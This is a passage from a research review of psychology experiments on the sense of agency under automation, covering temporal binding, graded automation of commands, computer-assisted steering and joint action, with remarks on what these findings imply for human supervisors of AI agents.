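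Wiesing and Zimmermann could not reproduce the equal binding. In each of their three experiments, with 26 people each, average estimates were shorter after a real press than after a recorded one (271 against 335 milliseconds, 315 against 351, and 378 against 410). The last experiment followed the original closely and replayed each participant's own movements. They suggest that the original study's less precise hand tracking may have affected its result, and conclude that binding does depend on intention. But someone watching a recording lacks both the movement and the intention, so either could explain the difference.

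Researchers who defend binding as a measure of agency can accept that causality contributes to it. Le and colleagues (2026) define binding by comparison with either an unintended action or an effect that the action did not cause, but only the first comparison can isolate the part due to voluntary action. Haggard therefore uses the term "intentional binding" only for the difference between voluntary and passive movements. If both movements cause the same tone, subtracting the passive result from the voluntary one should remove causality's contribution.

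The subtraction can leave only a small effect. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues with the motor and cord, people underestimated the 400-millisecond interval after a voluntary press by 155 milliseconds, but only 37 of those milliseconds depended on the movement being voluntary. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* similarly found that children and adults gave shorter estimates when an experimenter's action caused the effect than when nothing did, and even shorter estimates when they caused it themselves.

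A matched comparison must also keep everything else equal, which is difficult because people know when they are about to press a key but may not know when a motor will pull their finger down. *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments mixed intention with other possible causes of the shortening. *The sense of agency in near and far space* reports no difference between active and passive movements in a virtual-reality experiment. Overall, the evidence suggests that causality produces much of the effect and that moving voluntarily usually adds to it. It is unclear whether this addition comes from the intention or from being better able to predict one's own movement.

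Woolford and Suzuki's experiment tests predictability well because a machine took over most of the action. In the experiment, 46 students used motorised arms to move a cursor to one of two virtual buttons on a screen and press it, which produced a tone. They worked alone, with another student, or with a computer that chose a button at random, never switched, and pulled the participant's hand towards that button.

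Participants rated their sense of agency on a scale from −3 to +3, averaging 2.57 when working alone and −2.24 when working with the computer. Their time estimates barely differed, averaging about 495 milliseconds alone and 488 with the computer across all delays. Woolford and Suzuki explain that the computer moved smoothly and regularly, so participants could predict when the button would go down even though they had little control over it.

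By contrast, the two measures agreed when participants worked with a human partner. Participants who felt they were pressing the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their estimates when working alone, than those who did not. The partner who tended to lead the movement also showed more binding than the one who followed.

Some participants may have intentionally gone along with the computer, which could also have preserved binding. Because the experiment had no passive condition, it cannot show how much binding occurred in any of the three arrangements. It does show that ratings can fall sharply while time estimates barely change. Binding that survives automation is therefore poor evidence that operators still feel in control, particularly if the machine behaves regularly.

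### Why ratings and binding diverge

Cue integration is one explanation for why binding and ratings can differ. According to *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026), the background feeling of agency relies mainly on signals from movement and the senses, while the explicit judgement relies more on beliefs and context. If so, binding should follow the feeling, and ratings should follow the judgement. Participants switched on a virtual light bulb with active or passive hand movements. They rated their agency higher for active movements, whether or not the virtual hands moved with their own. Binding appeared only in the experiment where the virtual hands moved, and only when the bulb lit up after 200 milliseconds.

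Dewey and Knoblich tested whether people who showed more binding also gave higher agency ratings in the same task. The correlations were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, and none was significant. Random error in the binding scores probably does not fully explain these weak correlations, because scores at different delays correlated at between 0.41 and 0.72. However, the key presses fairly obviously caused the tones, so participants may not have needed to consult any feeling before answering. Woolford and Suzuki cite work by Imaizumi and Tanno in which people who reported more agency did show more binding.

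The two measures could also respond to the same change in conditions without being correlated across people. Automation could lower everyone's rating and everyone's binding, for example, even if the people with the highest ratings were not those with the most binding. Some people use the top of every scale and others avoid it, which would hide a relationship between people's ratings and their binding.

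Temporal binding has a more basic limitation for studying people who supervise AI agents. It needs a distinct action and a distinct effect a short time later, and the longest interval that Dewey and Knoblich mention is four seconds. An agent may work for an hour after receiving a request. A researcher could measure binding between the click on "approve" and the confirmation on the screen, but this would reveal little about how the supervisor experiences the hour of work. Despite their weaknesses, ratings can cover the whole task.

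### Actual control and error detection

Neither measure shows how much control a person has. Dewey and Knoblich's participants fully controlled whether a tone sounded, yet their confidence was well below the top of the scale. Woolford and Suzuki's participants had almost no influence over which button the computer chose, yet their time estimates were similar to those they gave when working alone. The researchers knew how much control participants had because they had built the apparatus. With an AI agent, researchers would have to vary the supervisor's instructions and interventions and measure how much the results changed.

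The measures also don't assess skill at catching errors. Most binding tasks contain no errors to catch, and the interval between clicking "approve" and seeing a confirmation is the same whether the approved work is sound or faulty. Supervisors could rate their control highly whether they checked every line or nothing at all. When researchers plant errors to measure detection, they also have to count the sound work that supervisors wrongly reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Brain responses to a machine's errors can suggest that a person noticed something wrong, but not that they corrected it.

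## Experiments that automate a command step by step

Commanding a machine usually involves noticing a problem, deciding what to do, setting the controls and confirming. Designers can automate these steps one at a time, and experimenters can do the same to see how people's sense of agency changes with each one. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known experiment of this kind.

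### An aircraft conflict at four levels

Thirteen people from Onera, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, followed a simulated plane along a planned route. On each trial, another aircraft appeared in the way, and the system marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, setting that heading with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had avoided the other aircraft.

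| Level of automation | Who chooses the heading | Who sets it | Who engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The machine detected the conflict at every level, so even "full operator control" left out the first step of the task.

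Participants completed nine trials at each level, three for each delay, with the levels in random order. After every trial they estimated the time between engagement and message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block of nine they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

Interval estimates rose and causal ratings fell with each step that the machine took over. Both effects were very large. Partial eta squared, the share of variation associated with one factor after setting aside the variation due to other factors, was 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker binding, and therefore a weaker sense of agency.

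At three of the four levels, the interval began with the same button press, but people's estimates of its length depended on what they had done before pressing. Choosing and setting the heading therefore seemed to contribute to their sense of causing the result. Berberian and colleagues considered this consistent with cue integration, and a simple comparison between the expected and actual outcomes would not explain it.

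The level of automation made no reliable difference at the 750-millisecond delay. Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding occurs within a range of delays that suits the task, much as rats learn to avoid a food most easily when illness follows after a normal time for digestion. A more mundane explanation is that the distortion grows in proportion to the delay. If automation made every interval seem 10 percent longer, it would add 225 milliseconds to the longest delay but only 75 to the shortest, and three judgements per person could easily be too few to detect a 75-millisecond difference.

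### Weaknesses of the aircraft experiment

Under full automation participants did not press a key, so they judged the interval from the green light and sound instead. This last step therefore changed the event they were timing as well as their control over it. The earlier steps do not have this problem and are better evidence. But even in those steps, participants who had just chosen a heading and turned the wheel had been busier than those who had only waited to press the key, and being busy may itself affect how long an interval seems.

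Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's interval estimates with their causal ratings, and the correlations averaged −0.84. Each correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers. If someone gave ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and estimates of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9 seconds, the correlation would be −0.91, even though most of the rise in the estimates comes from the one level with no key press. Almost any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. The result shows that ratings and estimates both changed with the level of automation, but it doesn't show that a single feeling produced both.

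The falling ratings were also accurate. Participants could see how much the machine was doing, and they reported causing less when they did less. They were rating causation rather than control. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* notes that the two can differ, using the example of someone riding an unfamiliar bicycle.

The design leaves out two things that matter for supervising AI. The machine always took over the steps in the same order, so no level had the person choose the heading and the machine do the rest, which is the arrangement closest to instructing an AI agent. The headings the machine proposed would avoid the conflict, so participants had no bad proposals to catch. The experiment also did not test whether people who felt more agency performed better.

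### Pressing a key when the computer prompts

*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) used a much simpler command and many more people. The study recruited 180 participants through a university's student mailing list and assigned each to one of three levels of automation. Some pressed a key whenever they liked to produce a tone. Others pressed it after the computer alerted them. For the rest, the computer triggered the tone. The tone came after 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar once to start it and again to end it.

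Everyone did this while remembering either two letters or eight. They later recognised the letters correctly 95 percent of the time when there were two and 77 percent when there were eight, so the longer list was clearly harder.

On average, people who pressed freely reproduced the interval as 29 milliseconds too short, those who waited for an alert as 31 milliseconds too long, and those who left the action to the computer as 84 milliseconds too long (F(2,178) = 6.19, p = 0.002). The loss grew with each step of automation, as in the aircraft experiment, but it was small compared with the scatter in the data (standard deviations of 367 to 413 milliseconds).

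The alert only prompted people to press a key. There was just one key, so the computer did not choose the action, and it still waited for the person to press it. Zanatto and colleagues concluded that even a minimal intrusion into people's decisions weakens their sense of agency.

The memory load had no overall effect and mattered only for people who waited for the alert. Their average error was 2 milliseconds with two letters and 61 with eight (interaction between automation and load, F(2,3161) = 3.84, p = 0.021). Zanatto and colleagues suggest that remembering the letters competed with the prompted press for mental resources. When the computer acted alone, there was no action for the load to disturb. The researchers had expected load to weaken agency in free pressing too, and suggest that the long delays hid the effect. *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021) reports a companion experiment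 by the same researchers with delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds, in which binding was strongest with the least automation and the lightest load. This is some evidence against the idea that automation affects binding only at long delays.

The load result is also some evidence against the idea that busy people simply misjudge time. If being busy made intervals seem shorter, participants should have reproduced shorter intervals with eight letters than with two, but in the alerted group they reproduced longer ones. However, participants were still holding the letters in mind while they reproduced the interval, so the load may have distorted the reproduction as well.

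Zanatto and colleagues recommend that systems give people information roughly two seconds before they have to intervene. Their data do not support this, because the experiment did not vary the time from alert to press. It varied the time from press to tone, and in the alerted group, binding appeared under light load when that time exceeded 1,750 milliseconds.

### Later experiments with other commands

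Later work has reproduced the fall in ratings much more consistently than the fall in binding.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked 43 students to inflate balloons on a screen. A bigger balloon earned more money, but a burst one earned nothing. After every balloon, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control of the inflation:

| How inflation started | Average control rating |
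|---|---|
| The person chose the key and the moment | 5.12 |
| The machine named the key, and the person chose the moment | 4.58 |
| The machine named the key and allowed two seconds, then started anyway | 4.10 |
| The machine started at a random moment | 3.77 |

Every difference between neighbouring levels was significant, even though the levels differed only in how inflation began. After that, the balloon always grew by itself and the participant decided when to stop, which was the only decision that affected the money. Ratings fell by more than a point while control over the earnings stayed the same. However, participants had read an explanation of the sense of agency beforehand, and before each balloon they read how inflation would start, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected.

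Chen and Zhang also measured risk-taking. Among balloons that did not burst, participants stopped after an average of 20.5 pumps at the highest level of automation, 21.2 at the next and 21.7 at the one below. The level without automation did not differ significantly from the others. Chen and Zhang conclude from a statistical model that automation reduced risk-taking by reducing the sense of agency. But participants gave their ratings after each balloon, so banking a large one may have made them feel more in control. The experiment cannot show whether the sense of agency affected risk-taking or the other way round.

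*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) likewise reports that users' agency ratings fell as a robot's autonomy rose through five settings, from none to full. The drop seemed to occur mainly in the middle of the range.

Restricting people's choices does not always reduce binding. In *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with the clock method, giving people full, partial or no freedom over which key to press and when. Binding was moderate to strong throughout, and the researchers found no evidence that the restrictions affected it, although they did reduce people's explicit experience of control. Similarly, in Woolford and Suzuki's shared-cursor experiment, ratings fell sharply while interval estimates barely changed.

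Other results favour a link between choice and binding. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (2013), Barlas and Obhi varied the number of keys people could choose from. According to the review *Social Agency as a continuum*, binding rose steadily with the number of options, even though the outcome stayed the same. A meta-analysis, summarised by the research funder Fundação BIAL in *Did you know the control you feel influences your action*, also found stronger binding for freely chosen actions. Free choice probably strengthens binding in some tasks, but the effect is too unreliable to use binding as a measure of how much of a decision a machine has taken over.

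### Choosing the action and leaving it to the computer

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied the arrangement missing from the aircraft experiment, in which a person decides and a machine carries out the decision. Earlier work with pairs of people had found that a leader showed binding to a follower's action but not to its result. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer.

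In their main experiment, which analysed data from 47 people, pressing a key made a synthetic voice say "left" or "right", and a game character then moved that way to win or lose ten points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants estimated the interval either from key press to voice or from voice to movement. After every 18 trials, they rated how much they had caused the character's movement, from 0 to 4.

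People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction. When the computer chose, they mostly said they had not, whether they won or lost points. Yet the character would not have moved without their press. They seem to have taken the question to be about the direction, which is the part that mattered to them.

Choosing the direction made no significant difference to participants' interval estimates. After a correction for interval length, participants underestimated the time from press to voice by an average of 42 milliseconds and overestimated the time from voice to movement by an average of 31 milliseconds. Didion and colleagues conclude that participants felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. An earlier experiment with 35 people and a less meaningful task gave similar results, with estimates increasing from one interval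 to the next along the chain.

The correction weakens this conclusion. The researchers predicted each error from the length of the interval and analysed the differences between the predicted and actual errors, which average about zero across the whole data set by construction. If the average for one interval is below zero, the average for another must be above it. The data therefore show more binding near the press than later, but they do not show that binding was absent at the end. Didion and colleagues do say that the uncorrected errors gave similar patterns. Another limitation is that the intervals began with different events, a key press and a spoken word, and no condition presented the same word and movement without the participant's press.

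### Deciding, carrying out and confirming

Of the three steps, deciding has the clearest effect on what people report. In the balloon task, ratings fell by about half a point when people could no longer choose which key to press, even though the choice had no effect on the balloon. Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency*, found the same effect when 150 recruits imagined situations such as planning a holiday. Ratings on a seven-point scale fell by about 1.9 points when an institution decided what people would do, 1.6 when it decided how and 1.4 when it decided when. The study used imagined rules rather than machines, and some of the questions were directly about freedom of choice, so part of the fall shows only that people understood the scenario.

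Kong argues that taking a decision away from a person can undermine their autonomy even when they still carry out the action and control the outcome. The second level of the aircraft experiment comes close to this case, because participants turned the wheel and pressed the button themselves but entered a heading that the machine had picked. Both measures already showed a weaker sense of control at this level.

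There is less evidence on how automating the carrying out of a command affects people's sense of control. Only the aircraft experiment automated this as a separate step, and by then the machine was already making the decision. People may lose more of their sense of control when a machine turns the wheel to a heading they chose than when it turns the wheel to a heading it chose itself. Didion and colleagues' participants felt that they caused movements the computer carried out, but nobody in the experiment moved the character directly, so we can't tell how much higher the ratings would have been if they had.

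Pressing a button to confirm an action preserves some sense of control. In the aircraft experiment, people who only pressed the button gave higher causal ratings and shorter interval estimates than people who only watched, though the change of interval makes the second result harder to interpret. In Zanatto and colleagues' experiment, the gain from a prompted press was about 53 milliseconds compared with leaving the action to the computer. In the balloon task, the gain was a third of a point, the smallest of the three differences.

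Part of the explanation may be whether the machine can act without the participant's press. The aircraft's new heading took effect only when the participant engaged it, but the balloon began to inflate after two seconds even if the participant did nothing. At that level of automation, participants lost both the free choice of when to act and the ability to prevent the action by not pressing, so it is unclear which loss lowered the ratings. Chen and Zhang cite a later experiment by Zanatto and colleagues in which restricting which action people took, or whether they acted, reduced the sense of agency, while restricting the timing had no significant effect. That would suggest that the ratings fell because participants could no longer prevent the action.

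An approval button for an AI agent resembles the third level of the aircraft experiment, in that the machine chooses and prepares an action and a person triggers it. If the results carry over, people who approve an agent's actions should feel more responsible for causing them than people who only watch, but less than people who choose the actions themselves. Approval requests are also prompts, so a heavy workload might weaken this feeling further, as it did for people who waited for Zanatto and colleagues' alert. Both ideas are hypotheses, because the laboratory button presses came seconds before a simple outcome and nobody had to judge whether the proposed action was a good one. A useful experiment would keep the prompt and the button press identical, vary only whether the machine really waits for the press, and include some bad proposals to see who refuses them.

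## Experiments with computer-assisted continuous control

In experiments on continuous control, people steer something with a mouse, a joystick or a pair of keys while a computer improves the result. They often report more control with this help, even though the object on the screen follows their input less closely. By contrast, people usually report less control when a machine takes over a command step by step.

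### A game with "magic" help

Metcalfe and Greene (2006), in *Metacognition of Agency*, had people play a computer game in which Xs and Os scrolled down the screen. Players moved a cursor to touch the Xs and avoid the Os. In some rounds, "turbulence" added random noise to the cursor's position. In others, the game helped players by counting an X as touched when the cursor only came close to it, which the researchers called "magic". After each round, players rated how much in control they had felt.

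Players felt more in control when they did well. But turbulence and magic also affected their ratings of control, and Metcalfe and Greene concluded that people know when they are in control and when they are not.

Later papers differ on what the magic rounds showed. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, cite the study as evidence that control ratings follow performance even when people know that outside help produced it. Metcalfe, Eich and Castel (2010), in *Metacognition of agency across the lifespan*, say it showed that students realised they were not fully in control. The two readings are compatible if players lowered their ratings because of the help but still gave higher ratings after a good round. Potts (2019) notes that nobody told the players about the magic beforehand, so they had to work it out from the game.

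In the 2010 experiments, college students noticed the computer's help, older adults were less sensitive to it, and children aged 8 to 10 took full credit for their improved scores. In some rounds, the cursor lagged by a quarter or half a second. Students felt more in control with this delay than with a comparably turbulent cursor, probably because a fixed delay follows a rule that players can learn to use.

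The outcome can affect people's ratings of control even when they are told to disregard it. In *Metacognition of agency* (Metcalfe, Eich and Miele, 2013), either all or three quarters of the Xs that players touched exploded. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) reports that players in one experiment were supposed to judge their control by the Xs they touched, not by the explosions. They still felt more in control when every touched X exploded, although they touched just as many in both cases. Metcalfe and colleagues call the outcome a "non-diagnostic cue" because people can observe it without checking whether their own actions went as they intended.

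### Ignoring the wrong commands

Wen and colleagues asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot travelled at a constant speed, and each tap of the left or right key turned it by 10 degrees after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, it gave hidden assistance by ignoring any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when the dot's heading was within 90 degrees of it. After each trial, the students rated how much they had controlled the dot, from 1 to 9.

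With assistance, the computer ignored 31.5 percent of key presses at a delay of 100 milliseconds, 43.5 percent at 400 milliseconds and 50.4 percent at 700 milliseconds. Participants still reported more control with assistance than without it at the two longer delays, and the same amount at the shortest. The researchers had warned them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but only one participant noticed that it ignored many commands while heading for the target.

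Performing well did not fully offset the effect of slow feedback on participants' sense of control. With assistance and a 400-millisecond delay, participants performed at least as well as they did without assistance at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control. Their ratings of control correlated more strongly with the delay (−0.38 on average) than with the assistance (0.14).

This experiment comes close to testing whether people shift weight from the feedback cue to the outcome cue. The delay made feedback less reliable, and the assistance improved the outcome. Under the weighting formula, a better outcome should therefore raise ratings more at long delays than at short ones, and it did.

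However, assistance also improved the outcome more at long delays, when people made more mistakes for the computer to ignore. At 100 milliseconds, participants took about as long and pressed about as many keys with assistance as without it, which may be why their ratings also stayed the same. The ratings would have shown the same pattern even if people gave the outcome the same weight at every delay.

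The result at 100 milliseconds is also hard to explain with cue integration. If people rely heavily on feedback when it is quick, they should have felt less in control when the computer ignored almost a third of their commands, but they did not. Perhaps they pressed the keys too quickly to tell which presses had worked.

Wen and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare the direct effects of delay and assistance on ratings with their indirect effects through performance. They concluded that performance mattered more, because the indirect effects added up to 0.28 and the direct effects to 0.26. But in a simplified version of the model, which they say fitted the data much better, the indirect effects add up to 0.24 and the direct effects to 0.25, so the data do not show which influence was stronger. The simplified model's perfect fit is not evidence for that model, because the only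 link removed was between delay and assistance, which the experiment's design had already made independent.

Hidden assistance could have misled participants about who was responsible for their success. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) tested this by telling people before each trial whether the computer would assist them. Oishi and colleagues report that these people still felt more in control with assistance, so not knowing about the help cannot fully explain the effect.

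Another possibility is that assistance improved the feedback as well as the outcome. Someone steering with a long delay tends to turn too far, see the error late and overcorrect. If a computer ignores the overcorrections, the person loses some individual commands, but the dot's overall movement may match their intentions better than it would without assistance.

### Success that depends on luck

Oishi and colleagues separated the outcome from the quality of the steering. Their 22 participants steered a similar dot, but the target switched between white and blue at random intervals. Participants succeeded if the target was white when they reached it and failed if it was blue. The dot responded after 250 or 750 milliseconds, and participants had to avoid either one or four obstacles.

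Participants could hardly time their arrival at the target, so success was mostly luck. On average, they reached a white target in 49.9 trials and a blue one in 48.1. Successful and failed trials did not differ significantly in duration or number of key presses. But participants reported more control over the dot after seeing the word "Success" than after seeing "Fail". The word appeared only after they had finished steering, so it must have changed how they judged what they had already done.

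This task tests the weighting formula more cleanly than the experiment with hidden assistance, because the difference between success and failure was the same at both delays. The formula implies that success should matter more at 750 milliseconds than at 250, but Oishi and colleagues report no such effect. They conclude that the ease of control and the result influenced the ratings independently. The experiment supports the idea that people combine cues, but not that they rely more on the outcome when feedback gets worse.

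The effect of success did depend on the number of obstacles. With four obstacles, successes raised ratings more and failures lowered them more. Oishi and colleagues suggest that people credited themselves for succeeding at a hard task and blamed circumstances when they failed. Participants could blame the computer because the instructions had falsely said it might ignore some key presses.

The wording of the question could also explain part of the effect. Someone asked how much they controlled the dot might consider whether it turned when they pressed a key, or whether it arrived at the right moment. The other questions researchers ask may also affect the answer. Oishi and colleagues cite work by Wen's group suggesting that people rely more on how they see the dot move when they also have to judge its delay, and more on their performance when they only rate their control.

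### From obstruction to full automation

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in small steps. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage, which the researchers called the level of automation. If a is this level written as a fraction, the cursor appeared at:

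a × (centre of the bar) + (1 − a) × (position set by the joystick)

At 90 percent automation, a joystick movement that would have shifted the cursor 100 pixels without assistance shifted it only 10. At 100 percent, the joystick had no effect. Negative levels made the error larger instead of smaller.

The experimenters did not tell participants about the automation. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so participants could not see it start moving before they moved the joystick. It also disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. After each trial, they rated their control and performance from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with those for unassisted steering.

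| Level of automation | Error shown if the person is off by 100 pixels | Control rating | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | 133 | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | 67 | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 34 | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | 5 | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | 0 | Lower | Higher |

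Ueda and colleagues conclude that people's sense of agency increased with automation and began to decline above 90 percent. The increase is less certain than the decline, because control ratings were significantly higher than in unassisted steering only at 33 percent automation. Ratings changed little between 33 and 90 percent, and people with a tenth of their normal influence over the cursor felt about as much in control as people with full influence.

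Although participants had no influence at full automation, their control ratings did not differ significantly from those at −66 percent, where the cursor responded to every movement but exaggerated their errors. A bad result seems to have reduced their feeling of control about as much as a complete loss of control did.

The task helps explain why participants still felt some control. They moved the joystick to follow the bar, and the computer moved the cursor to follow the same bar, so the cursor tended to go the same way as the participant's hand even when the hand had no effect on it. Anyone who deliberately steered away from the bar would have discovered the automation at once, but the instructions gave participants no reason to try.

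Ueda and colleagues explain the decline by a change in how much weight participants gave to two cues: their performance, and the mismatch between their own steering and the cursor's movement. They suggest that participants could not judge the mismatch at low levels of automation, because they never saw where the joystick alone would have put the cursor, but that at 95 percent the mismatch became obvious enough to outweigh the good performance. A later analysis of their data fits this account, since people felt less in control when the mismatch was larger. However, a simple comparator model, in which a mismatch reduces the sense of control only above a threshold, would predict the same decline without any change in weights. The researchers did not measure how reliable either cue was.

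They make a testable prediction. If people lose the feeling of control only when they notice a mismatch, that feeling should survive even higher levels of automation in machines that are hard to predict. Their example is a tanker, which responds to the helm only after a long delay.

Ueda and colleagues recommend leaving operators a small share of continuous control, which they say may be enough to preserve the sense of agency and might prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. Their experiments did not test whether it prevents that problem, because the automation never failed and nobody had to take over. In their example traces, the participant's own steering drifted further from the target as assistance increased. The cursor did not show this drift, so an operator might feel in control while steering too badly to take over.

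### Assisted pointing

In 2012, Coyle, Moore and colleagues used temporal binding instead of ratings to measure how computer assistance affects people's sense of control, in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. Participants used a mouse to hit one of two targets on a screen, and a beep followed 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds later. An algorithm either left the pointer alone or pulled it towards the nearest target with mild, medium or high strength. At high strength, the pointer continued to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

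Twenty-four people estimated the interval between hitting the target and hearing the beep. On average, they underestimated it by 17 milliseconds without assistance and by 16 with mild assistance. They overestimated it by 10 milliseconds with medium assistance and by 5 with high assistance. Only the difference between mild and medium assistance was significant. Coyle and colleagues interpret this as a tipping point, and think a computer can help up to that point without weakening the sense of agency. Participants' comments suggested that they noticed even the mild assistance, so noticing help did not by itself reduce binding.

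The evidence for a tipping point is fairly weak. The overall difference between the four levels was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the averages differed by less than 30 milliseconds, while the standard deviations were between 70 and 86 milliseconds. The assistance also could not raise the sense of agency much by improving the outcome, because participants could hit the targets without help and the beep came whether or not they had done so quickly.

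*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment in which Kumar and Srinivasan varied the outcome as well. Participants used a joystick to aim at targets, with low, medium or full control over its movement. They then pulled a trigger, which made a circle appear after a short interval. Binding fell as automation increased, but only when they missed the target. Success therefore seems able to compensate for lost control in time estimates as well as in ratings.

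### Assisted driving

Driving combines continuous control with assistance that people know about. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, review a simulator study in which the car corrected the steering only when it was leaving the road. Drivers still reported a weaker sense of agency than when they drove manually. The review suggests that drivers could easily feel the interventions and took them into account in their answers.

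The kind of assistance may matter as much as the amount. The review describes a remote-control system for construction machinery. It blended the operator's movements with an ideal path, and operators performed better while feeling about as much in control as they did when operating manually. When the system instead helped them reach the goal without closely following their movements, their sense of agency fell sharply, and the good outcome did not make up for the loss of moment-to-moment feedback.

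The driving review argues that drivers who lose their sense of agency may disengage and respond late in an emergency. It cites a study in which people braked more slowly when using cruise control than when controlling the speed themselves. The review attributes the delay to drivers being unprepared to move and having to switch tasks. Either could slow braking without any change in the sense of agency, so the study does not show that a weaker sense of agency delays braking.

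A driver's sense of agency is also difficult to measure during a journey. Asking for a rating interrupts the driving, and measuring temporal binding requires a delay between action and effect that would make the car hard to steer. The review proposes introducing a small disturbance, such as a slight deviation from the driver's course, to see whether the driver corrects it. This would be more relevant to oversight than a rating because it measures whether the driver notices and responds. But a driver might also leave the deviation alone because they trust the car to correct it, so a failure to respond would be weak evidence of how much control they feel.

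### Why the sense of agency falls in some experiments and rises in others

In Berberian and colleagues' aircraft experiment, the machine took over whole steps, and people could see that they no longer performed them. In the steering experiments, people kept acting throughout, and the computer changed the effects of their actions. Because they and the machine aimed at the same target at the same time, it was hard to tell which had produced the result. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Even Ueda and colleagues' participants reported less control once the computer did nearly everything.

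Better outcomes are another part of the explanation. Assistance can raise people's sense of agency this way only if they would do worse without it. When a long delay made the dot hard to steer, assistance raised people's ratings of their control. With a short delay, it improved neither performance nor ratings. Most experiments with single commands left little room for assistance to improve the outcome. In the experiment by Zanatto and colleagues, for example, the tone sounded whether the person or the computer triggered it, so automation took over some of what the person did without giving them a better result.

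Concealing the assistance matters less consistently. Under Wegner and Wheatley's condition of exclusivity, people should feel more agency when they don't know about a rival cause. The simulator study fits this, since drivers felt the car intervene and reported less control. But Inoue and colleagues' participants knew about the assistance and still felt more in control with it. In *Task‑irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people were told that a moving circle would often stop by itself. When it did, they still rated their control over stopping it at almost 6 out of 10. Knowing in general that a machine is helping may affect people's sense of control less than feeling it override a particular movement.

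Berberian and colleagues also asked a different question from the steering experiments. They asked about causing the result, while the steering experiments asked about control over the dot or cursor. Someone who shares the work with a computer may reasonably say that they caused less of the result but that the object did more of what they wanted. The increases in sense of control also come mainly from ratings, which can differ from binding. But Kumar and Srinivasan found that success also changed how automation affected binding, which suggests that the choice of measure is not the whole explanation.

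No experiment has kept the steering task and the quality of the result the same while separately varying whether people keep steering, whether they know about the assistance, and whether it noticeably overrides them. Until one does, the most plausible conclusion is that automation lowers the sense of agency when people notice that they are no longer contributing, and can preserve or raise it when they keep contributing and the results improve.

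### Feeling in control because the machine succeeds

The steering experiments show that people can overestimate their control, a risk that a fall in control ratings does not reveal. Participants who felt more in control while the computer ignored up to half of their commands were wrong about how closely the dot obeyed them. They were right that it was going where they wanted, but only because the computer had the same goal.

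The same assistance would have worked against a participant whose goal differed from the computer's. If a participant had wanted to steer the dot past the square, the computer would have ignored every attempt to turn it away while it was heading roughly towards the square. Participants could no longer turn the dot away in this situation from the first assisted trial onwards, but they would have found out only by trying.

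Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen the sense of agency if it improved performance without the operator's awareness. A supervisor would then have reason to distrust that sense. A programmer who makes many small edits while an AI assistant silently repairs their mistakes is in a similar position to the students steering the dot. If the results carry over, the programmer will feel most in control when the assistant is doing well, but this feeling will be poor evidence of whether they could stop or redirect it when it does badly.

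## Experiments in which the machine is a partner that can act

In the steering experiments, the computer blended its help into the person's own movements. A machine can also be a separate partner that can do the same job as the person, such as pressing a stop button in time. Experiments with such partners test whether people feel less in control of something they did themselves because another person or a machine could have done it.

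### Diffusion of responsibility

People tend to feel less responsible for acting, and for the outcome, when others could act too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the best-known example, a bystander in an emergency is less likely to help when in a crowd than when alone with the victim. People also put less effort into shared work and take bigger risks in groups.

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, suggest that a possible partner makes deciding harder. Someone who is alone only has to decide when to act, but someone with a partner also has to guess what the partner will do and decide whether to wait for it. People may feel less control over a result when they found it hard to decide on the action that produced it. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* (2021) describes a different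 mechanism, in which a co-actor makes the cause of the outcome ambiguous, so it is easier to hold someone else responsible.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by making it obvious who acted while leaving people to guess what the partner will do.

### Stopping games with a human partner

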